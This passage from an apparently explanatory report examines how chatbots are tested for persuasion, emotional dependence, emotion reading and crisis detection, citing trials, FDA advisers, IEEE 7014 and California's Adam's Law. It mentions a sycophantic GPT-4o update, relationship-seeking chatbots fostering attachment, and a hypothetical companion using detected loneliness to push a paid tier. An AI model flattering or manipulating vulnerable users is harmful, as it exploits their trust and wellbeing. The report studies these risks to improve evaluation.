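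The later experiments support each side on different criteria. Researchers can clearly measure persuasion, and an AI that outperforms champion debaters in seconds is arguably something new. But the fading effects suggest that much of the influence is reversible, and no experiment has come close to showing thousands of deaths. OpenAI had a reasonable case that persuasion did not fit its framework, but a weaker one for having no other threshold, since a risk can fall well short of the framework's criteria and still be a good reason to delay a companion chatbot.

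The change probably made no difference to the GPT-4o update, because a test of political persuasion would not have measured flattery. But it left OpenAI's framework without a threshold of persuasive power that would require safeguards before release. The company's tests for emotional reliance do not replace such a threshold, because they measure only what a model writes.

### The limit on what researchers may do to participants

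No ethics board should let researchers test directly whether a chatbot can talk people out of their savings. Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they measured small changes as a sign of larger risks. An internal DeepMind board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Because experiments must avoid real harm, they cannot reproduce the significant harm on which the EU's ban on manipulation depends.

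Researchers have dealt with this limit in two ways. DeepMind let Gemini push people towards choices that might have been bad for them, but the consequences were fictitious. The donation study had real consequences, but the AI was raising money for a genuine charity. Neither study shows what happens when a chatbot pushes someone towards a choice that is both real and harmful. People may be more careful with their life savings than with £1, or they may be more desperate and easier to mislead.

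A developer could narrow this gap without hurting anyone. It could vary the bonus from 10p to £10 to see whether participants become harder to persuade as the stakes rise. It could measure how well unfair tactics work by having the chatbot use them for something harmless, such as persuading participants to choose one of two equally good pens. For the most serious situations, it could use simulated participants. DeepMind was able to make Gemini more adversarial with simulated participants than with people, but such tests can only estimate the effect on a real person.

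Vulnerable users are the hardest to study. Someone with mania may be the most likely to spend recklessly after a chatbot's encouragement, but researchers also have the least right to expose them to it. King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. A developer that has tested only healthy adults should not claim that its product is safe for people in crisis.

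A debriefing may not fully reverse changes in participants' beliefs. DeepMind's participants had to show that they understood the deception, but they reported their final beliefs before it was revealed, so the study did not measure whether those beliefs returned to where they had started. Since a political conversation can affect beliefs for months, researchers should measure beliefs again after the debriefing and contact participants whose beliefs have not returned to where they started.

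The experiments can also make AI more dangerous, because conversations labelled with their effect on the participant could be used to train a more persuasive model. The 2025 study showed that this kind of training works. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow its researchers to share most transcripts, partly for this reason and partly because they contain personal data. Outside auditors may therefore need to inspect the transcripts on the institute's or the developer's own computers, without taking copies.

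## Trials that follow users for weeks

Researchers can measure persuasion in one conversation, but to measure emotional reliance they have to question the same people several times over weeks. They also need a comparison group, because people's lives change over a month whether or not they use a chatbot.

People who join a study during a lonely spell often feel better a month later without any help, and researchers who followed only chatbot users might credit the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve this, since loneliness may be why a person talks to a chatbot for an hour a day. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from what the researchers assigned.

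### ChatGPT by text and by voice

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss a subject of their choice, a daily personal question (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

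Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, so the baseline for both included any attachment that had already formed.

By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone had used the chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

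The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate differences in the final score after allowing for the starting score, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. The last column shows how scores varied with that time.

| Outcome | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Personal questions against free choice | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
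| Socialising | None reported | +0.03 (could be chance) | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The last column contains only correlations, because nobody assigned participants to different amounts of talking time. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged almost 28. Those who talked longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but growing loneliness may have made them talk longer, or something else, such as a break-up halfway through the month, may have caused both. A trial could test these explanations by assigning some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

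The voice results come from random assignment, but adjusting for time spent makes them weaker evidence. Participants with the engaging voice talked 42% longer each day than those using text. If a pleasant voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, a comparison that holds time constant misses that harm. A developer deciding whether to release a voice mode also needs the unadjusted comparison, since real users choose how long to talk.

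All the differences between assigned groups were small, and the advantage of voice shrank with longer use. Among people who talked for longer, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and Maes, 2026) reports a further result, apparently from the same trial. After 28 days of five-minute personal conversations, participants' preference for seeking support from people had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for support from AI had risen by 11.6%. A change in stated preference does not show that participants spent less time with friends. But if preferences change before behaviour does, measuring them could give an early warning in a trial too short to catch the change in behaviour.

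### A chatbot at five levels of warmth

Fang and colleagues varied how people talked to the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, confiding in them or claiming feelings and life experience. The researchers found a pattern that goes with relationship-seeking in the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes, then added or subtracted that pattern at different strengths.

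This produced five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (the warmest). Users could not easily change the model's manner. When simulated users told it to act more like a tool or a close friend, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point out of ten. The score moved by about four points in models whose manner came from a written instruction.

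In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants' sadness at finishing the week's conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less and less understood. A developer that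 collected ratings after one conversation, as in the usual training on user preferences, would have measured the appeal at its highest and missed the growing attachment.

Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower for the warmest version. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28, slightly closer to the peak than to the unaltered model. Testing only a product's most intimate setting could therefore miss the one that creates the strongest attachment.

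Relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation. After four weeks, however, the estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, though no worse than those who had talked to the model only once.

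The researchers also sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they became more or less sad to leave it. They treated the 23% who liked it less but became sadder to leave it as showing signs of dependency. They estimated that using a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one increased this share by about 4.3 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 users. When the conversations were also personal, the estimate was one extra person for every 11 users.

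"Dependency" may be too strong a word. The researchers did not diagnose anyone, and because every participant had to fall into one of four groups, small random changes in ratings would have put some people in this group. The difference between versions is better evidence than the 23%, because random changes should affect all versions about equally.

The study also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. These participants were about twice as likely to stay as people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not assigned people at random between the two trials.

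### Two weeks without AI

Neither project randomly assigned anyone to go without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

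Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported, while working hours did not change noticeably. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing.

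The effect on loneliness is small, and several features of the trial make it uncertain:

- The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found.
- 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did, and the people who left may have differed in how lonely they were. A reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results.
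- Participants knew which group they were in. Those who stayed off AI for two weeks also received $80 for it, compared with $5.71 for one day.

The result needs to be replicated in a second trial before anyone bases policy on it, but it is still a reason to test assistants for reliance even if people use them for tasks like spreadsheets. In this trial, the length of time participants had been using ChatGPT predicted the effect of giving it up, but their daily minutes of use did not. A developer that monitors only very heavy users could therefore miss this kind of change.

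The longest of these randomised trials lasted four weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, for about a year. They concluded that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, partly because users spend less time with people. But they did not assign anyone to use or avoid the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants came back. They corrected statistically for the losses, but the correction depends on assumptions about the 743 people who left, who may have recovered and lost interest or been too unwell to answer.

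The choice of comparison can also change a trial's conclusion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Habit alone is therefore a poor measure of harm, and trials should also record what the habit has replaced.

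### Therabot

In the United States, software intended to treat a mental illness can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to provide evidence before selling it. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, shows what such evidence might look like. Dartmouth describes it as the first trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI.

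In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to the chatbot, Therabot, and the rest to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users' symptoms improved significantly, and they trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional.

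Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can show whether it is better than no treatment during the wait, but not whether it is better than a self-help book, an ordinary chatbot or a weekly call from a kind stranger. People who know they are waiting may put off trying to get better, which could make Therabot look more effective than it is. It is also unclear whether the participants had been diagnosed. Dartmouth says they had, but Psychiatric News (2025) reports that they described their own symptoms.

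According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described Therabot's safety arrangements to the committee. A classifier looked for signs of crisis and offered the user ways to get help. Staff also read every message in near real time, checked whether Therabot's replies were appropriate, assessed participants' risk when necessary and intervened clinically. The summary does not record how often staff intervened.

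The number of staff interventions matters for a release decision. If staff never had to act, the trial is fair evidence about Therabot alone. If they often corrected replies or phoned people at risk, the trial tested Therabot together with a clinical team, and a company that sold the chatbot without that team would be selling a product the trial did not test. A trial report should therefore list each intervention, what prompted it, and whether the classifier had already detected the problem.

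Jacobson also told the committee that his team first trained models on peer-support forums and on psychotherapy transcripts, and that both kinds of data led to unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

An FDA advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist.

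The advisers wanted trials to use stronger comparisons than a waiting list and to exclude as few people as possible. Besides scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, the measures would include how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision and give the chatbot more independence in stages. After launch, the maker would watch for changes in performance and for overuse, and patients and clinicians would have a clear way to report harm.

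The advisers thought the chatbot would be much riskier if it were sold without a prescription, and riskier still if it also diagnosed its users. They said current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted large separate trials and continuous oversight by clinicians, even when a doctor had prescribed the chatbot.

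The advice has not become a rule. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. It suggests assessing a device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with confirmation in clinical use. Regulators would demand more of devices that act more freely or whose mistakes could do more harm. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

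The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had warned against this at the November meeting, saying the agency too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) claims that the government already lets medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven, apparently through an FDA pilot, but this needs confirmation from the agency.

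Adam Moen, who writes for the maker of a wellbeing app, checked the FDA's list of authorised AI devices on 29 September 2026. The list had grown to 1,614 entries, and Moen found no generative AI for mental health among them (*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, 2026). So no product of this kind had met the standard the advisers described.

### What the medical standard adds

A medical trial starts from the product's intended use, a statement of who it is for and what it should do for them. A trial can disprove "reduces symptoms in adults with moderate depression who are not in therapy", but "supports your wellbeing" is too vague to test. A companion chatbot's developer could write a similarly specific statement for its safety case, such as "adults who use the app every evening for three months do not see their friends less often than similar adults without it".

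Researchers also choose the main outcomes, called endpoints, before they see any results. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could then publish whichever outcome made its product look good. Zhao and colleagues registered their endpoints in advance and disclosed that they had later changed their main statistical analysis, so readers can judge whether the change mattered.

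An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial, whether or not the product seems to have caused it. Researchers record these events in every group and compare the totals. If six chatbot users and one person in the comparison group go into hospital, the difference needs investigating, even though no single case proves that the chatbot caused harm.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button, which they used only to report technical problems. This is reassuring about sudden distress but less so about reliance or mania, because someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends may not think of that as harm, and someone becoming manic may feel wonderful. Researchers would detect more of these problems by regularly asking participants about sleep, spending, medication and contact with other people. They should also ask people who drop out the same questions.

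In riskier medical trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board examines the results while the trial runs. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product, can see which group is doing worse even when the researchers cannot. They can recommend stopping the trial, and a sponsor needs a very good reason to refuse. Without a board, people who hope to launch the product often decide whether the trial continues.

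A board needs stopping rules written in advance, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If it checks the data five times at equal intervals and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore tend to demand stronger evidence early on. They may accept a weaker signal for a serious harm than for a benefit, since someone may die if a dangerous trial continues, which is worse than the money and time lost by stopping a safe one by mistake.

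### Whether the standard suits chatbots

Models change faster than trials finish. Fang and colleagues published their results on GPT-4o on 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to the same model, so their trial could not have covered it. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, told the FDA's committee that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency.

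Jacobson proposed that developers keep testing their own models while the FDA audits how they do it. The agency also has a procedure called the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes planned updates and how it will check them. Both approaches work best for small changes. An update that alters the chatbot's personality probably needs a new trial. The developer could keep the old version in service until the trial ends, since it chooses when to make such changes.

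Another possible answer is to test a trait and not just a product, as Kirk and colleagues did. They scored 100 models for relationship-seeking on the same scale as their own five versions. A developer could score a new model this way before release and use the trial's results to predict how attached users would become. This prediction would assume that relationship-seeking affects users the same way in a much more capable model, so the developer should occasionally check it with a smaller trial.

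Makers of general assistants object that they do not claim to treat anyone. This matters legally because FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices under discussion by their intended use. At the meeting, the psychologist Thomas Hull argued that Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, was a low-risk wellness product and did not need strict new rules. Zuckerman replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis.

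People turn to general assistants for emotional support, whatever the developers claim about them. A developer doesn't need to prove that its assistant cures depression, but even without making a medical claim, it can set a trial's endpoints in advance, record adverse events and appoint a monitoring board.

The hardest objection to answer is that volunteers differ from people in crisis. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join Zhao and colleagues' trial, and those most reliant on AI may well have refused. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample matching the British population by age, gender and race, so it contains few people in acute danger.

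Therabot's researchers went further by recruiting people with symptoms and having staff read every message. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that later trials should include people with several conditions at once, as real patients often have. A developer could follow the committee's stepwise approach, starting with stable patients under close supervision and admitting people at higher risk only if the board agrees. Supervision protects participants but also makes the trial less like ordinary use, where nobody monitors the messages. A trial of a few hundred people is also too small to rule out a harm that affects one user in ten thousand.

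## Testing how well a system reads emotion

Therabot's crisis classifier and ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations both depend on software reading the user correctly. Researchers often call this ability "emotion recognition", a term that covers three different tasks.

When a user tells a voice assistant "I'm fine" in a flat tone, the assistant can label her expression as most listeners would, perhaps as calm. It can also try to infer what she feels, which may be despair, or to detect whether she is at risk of suicide. Knowing her feelings would not be enough to determine that risk, because most people in despair are in no immediate danger and someone in danger may feel calm.

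| Task | Source of the correct answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling an expression | The label most observers choose | Observers can agree and still be wrong |
| Inferring a feeling | The person's own report | People may hide a feeling or be unable to name it |
| Detecting risk | A clinician's assessment, or what the person later does | Clinicians disagree, and an alarm that leads to help can look false afterwards |

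### Faces are weak evidence of feelings

The main scientific objection to emotion recognition comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review that examines the common belief that a scowl reveals anger, a pout sadness and so on. It cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which compared people's facial movements with other evidence of what they felt. The expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% for particular emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31.

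A system that relies on the expected facial expression to detect an emotion would miss most episodes of it. Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. In two studies of judo champions, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners showed the cheek-raising smile that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did. The system's rate of false alarms is harder to estimate, because most studies did not report how often people make the same face without the emotion. Barrett noted that people also scowl when concentrating.

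Later evidence gives more support to the common belief that expressions reveal emotion, at least for groups. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos and found that expressions predicted the average feeling about each video with high accuracy, though individuals varied widely. A film studio could use such averages to learn which scenes frighten audiences, but a chatbot has to interpret one person's face, so it can't rely on errors canceling out as they do across an audience.

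Context helps human observers too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency, and observers judged the photographs differently once they knew the scenario. A test that shows a system only faces without context may therefore measure an ability that users never need.

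Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, criticize researchers for nearly always asking observers to name an expression and rarely measuring what the observers do next. A chatbot's next action is its reply, so an evaluation should score both how it labels the emotion and how it replies.

### Language models outscore people on written tests

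Most chatbots process text, in which people can state their feelings directly. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask how to calm oneself or help a colleague. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theory. Some of the questions are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. But the models also beat people by 30 percentage points on a test with copyrighted questions, which suggests that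 memory does not fully explain their scores.

These results show that the models have a lot of knowledge about emotions, but not that they can tell what a particular user feels. The short stories contain all the necessary facts, and Alfonso has no reason to hide anything. One of the test batteries has a section on faces, voices and gestures, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use it. They also warn that the tests come from Western countries and that real conversations are more ambiguous.

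Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models a harder test, and the scores were much lower. They wrote 480 questions in Chinese and English, some describing an obvious emotion and others a concealed one. For crisis recognition, the models had to rate the severity of a user's crisis on a five-level scale.

| Model | Obvious emotion, English / Chinese | Hidden emotion, English / Chinese | Crisis level, English / Chinese |
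|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% / 67% | 32% / 58% | 64% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% / 67% | 38% / 57% | 72% / 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% / 67% | 33% / 48% | 58% / 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% / 54% | 24% / 39% | 42% / 42% |

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the nine tended to overestimate danger when the signals conflicted. When a user complained about stress at work but mentioned looking forward to a holiday, several rated the risk as elevated because of isolated negative phrases. The percentages alone would not show this, since rating a calm user as suicidal loses the same mark as rating a suicidal user as calm.

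Models that read emotions well did not always hold the conversations raters preferred. GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models on the English reading tasks but eighth when raters compared the models' conversations. Kimi K2 ranked first for conversation despite scoring lower than GPT-5 on the reading tasks. Raters' preferences do not prove that a model is safe, as the GPT-4o update showed, but the gap between the two rankings is a good reason to report the scores separately.

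### Voice tests that use the same actors and sentences

Software that infers emotion from speech often scores above 90%. A standard test, described in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026), uses 535 recordings of ten actors speaking ten fixed German sentences. One model scored 92.67% on it. Because every actor speaks the same sentences, the sentences in the test also appear in training. On other data, accuracy is typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower when both the speakers and the sentences are new than when only the speakers are new.

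Models may also learn to recognise the speaker. If an actor's angry recordings appear in both the training and test data, a model can match the voice without learning much about anger. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed an audit that trains the same model twice, once with recordings split at random and once with no speaker appearing in both the training and test data. The difference between the two scores shows how much the first depends on familiar voices. They applied the audit to seven model configurations from five published papers, and a developer could run it on its own product.

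General voice assistants may also read tone less well than specialised software. *MERaLiON-SER* (MERaLiON Team, 2025) reports that the team's speech model consistently outperformed large general audio models in tests that included English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team tested its own model, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

### Whose emotions systems misread

All nine models in Lv and colleagues' study recognised hidden emotions better in Chinese than in English. GPT-5's gap was 26 percentage points, which is surprising because its developer works mainly in English. The research team is based in China, so subtle hints may have become less clear in translation. Before attributing such a gap to the model, testers should check that native speakers of both languages find the questions equally hard.

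Culture can also affect the facial expressions a system has to read. In the study of reactions to videos, many expressions were more nuanced in Japan than in North America or Europe. A detector adjusted for American faces could therefore treat a distressed Japanese user as calm.

Training data often leaves out older people. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a finding that only five of 92 speech datasets included people over 65. The study compared teenagers with adults over 55 as they acted out emotions in Danish and English. Testing with acted emotions is an easy way to look for differences between groups, but it cannot show how well the software recognizes real distress.

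*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) had Llama 3.1 identify emotions while playing people from different groups. Accuracy was lower for personas from under-represented groups, and lowest for low-income Black women. This reveals stereotypes in the model but does not measure the error rate for real Black women. Scores also depend heavily on the number of possible answers. Without a persona, the model chose the correct word from a list of 135 15.2% of the time, but got 87.1% right when the researchers grouped the words into six broad emotions.

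Published error rates for different accents and for neurodivergent people seem scarce. An autistic user may speak in a flat tone while feeling content, and a system trained on recordings of actors could mistake that for sadness. A developer that wants to make claims about accuracy for these users will probably have to collect the evidence itself.

An overall detection rate can hide poor performance in a small group. If a detector finds 95% of people at risk but only 80% of those in a group that makes up a tenth of them, it finds nearly 97% of the others at risk. A test with 200 people at risk would include about 20 from that group. If the detector found 16 of them, its true detection rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the test would need many more people from the group.

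### Most alarms are false when risk is rare

A risk detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.15% of users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

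Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk. The detector flags 1,425 of them and misses 75, or 1 in 20. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

A developer could overlook this problem by testing on equal numbers of people at risk and not at risk. On that test, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Developers should recalculate that percentage using the share of users they expect to be at risk. They also need to test many ordinary conversations, because even 3,000 without a false alarm would only show that the false alarm rate is probably below 0.1%.

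Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. The table shows three possible settings for a million users. The figures for the strict and sensitive settings are invented.

| Setting | Sensitivity / specificity | People missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% / 99.9% | 300 | 999 | 55% |
| Middle | 95% / 99% | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
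| Sensitive | 99% / 95% | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. Moving from strict to middle finds 225 more people, with about 40 extra false alarms for each. Moving from middle to sensitive finds another 60, with about 666 extra false alarms for each. If an alarm only makes the chatbot ask how the user is and offer a crisis line, the developer might judge a missed person 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the middle setting then does the least harm. If an alarm sends police to the user's home, a false one can be traumatic, so the developer might judge a missed person only four times as bad. In that case the strict setting is best.

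A product can use several thresholds, with a gentle question at a low score and a human reviewer at a higher one. Follow-up questions reduce false alarms, but they also miss some people the first check correctly flagged. Suppose a second check has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Using it on the middle setting's alarms would raise the share that are correct from 12% to 56%, but the two checks together would miss about 1 in 7 of the people they should flag. The safety case should report the errors of the whole sequence, including what the chatbot does for people it never flags.

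### Reading and influence need a joint test

Reading emotion more accurately can also make a system more dangerous. A companion chatbot that detects a user's loneliness at two in the morning could suggest calling a friend or use the moment to offer the paid tier. McStay (2025), in *Emulated Empathy*, lists manipulation and the commodification of people's inner lives among the concerns about systems that imitate empathy.

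There is little direct evidence of how much reading someone's mood adds to persuasion. In the Oxford and AI Security Institute experiments, personal information about participants added little, but the researchers did not test whether a chatbot could wait until someone was vulnerable before trying to persuade them.

Testing emotion reading and persuasion separately could entirely miss the danger of combining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of users are at a low moment, and that a sales message persuades 12% of them and 2% of everyone else. If every user gets the message, 3% buy, and 40% of the buyers are at a low moment. If the chatbot detects low moments perfectly and sends the message only then, 1.2% of users buy. The product looks less persuasive overall because fewer users buy, even though all the buyers are now at a low moment.

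A developer could randomly assign participants to three versions of a chatbot that recommends one of two equally good products. The first version would receive an accurate reading of the participant's mood, the second another participant's reading, and the third no reading. If the first version changed more choices than the second, accurate readings would be increasing the chatbot's influence. The developer should also compare the versions separately for moments when participants feel low.

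Testers can measure propensity more cheaply with simulated users. They could run pairs of conversations that are identical except that one user says she is lonely, and count the replies in each that contain a sales pitch or encourage the user to keep talking. A clearly higher count when the user says she is lonely would be a reason to hold the product back, even before anyone had measured its effect on people.

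Removing a system's ability to read emotion would also remove its crisis safeguard. A developer can instead use a separate risk detector and keep its output away from the software that sells upgrades or sends notifications. This separation is harder when one language model both reads the message and writes the reply, so testers still have to check how the finished product behaves.

### What IEEE 7014 asks of developers

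IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a voluntary standard for these systems. The *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), known as IEEE 7014, covers their development, deployment and retirement. It applies to technology that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states, which includes a chatbot that only sounds caring as well as software that analyses faces. The IEEE working group says the standard is meant to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation.

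In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action*, members of the group explain that the standard contains requirements and tools developers can use to assess their own products. IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, a separate article on the issues behind the standard, says the maker should be able to tell anyone affected how and why the system selects emotional data, models the person's state and acts on it. For a companion chatbot, an auditor could ask for the data behind a judgement that a user is lonely, the error rate of such judgements, and a list of every feature that uses them.

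*Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1, 2026) extends the IEEE 7014 standard to general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or co-pilot. IEEE's board approved it on 12 February 2026. According to the Emotional AI Lab, it contains 29 recommendations covering a product from first concept to retirement, and developers can audit against it and courts can cite it. An IEEE recommended practice describes what IEEE prefers, whereas a standard sets requirements for anyone who claims to comply. A developer that cites either document in a safety case should list the provisions it followed and attach the test results, because general compliance with an ethics document does not show how many people in crisis its detector misses.

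## Laws that require an assessment before release

Both IEEE documents are voluntary, but some governments now require companies to assess certain chatbots before release. In California, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill.

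From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator is whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians, so a start-up that builds a companion on another company's model must do the assessment itself.

### Which chatbots and users Adam's Law covers

Adam's Law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give adaptive, human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The law also exempts colleges and employers when they provide a chatbot only for teaching or for their own staff.

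Operators can either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. Phones and app stores will send apps a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. For chatbots that people open in a web browser, the operator will need other evidence, and California's proposed regulations would not let it rely on the user's own word. An operator that keeps children out only has to check ages and publish how it does so.

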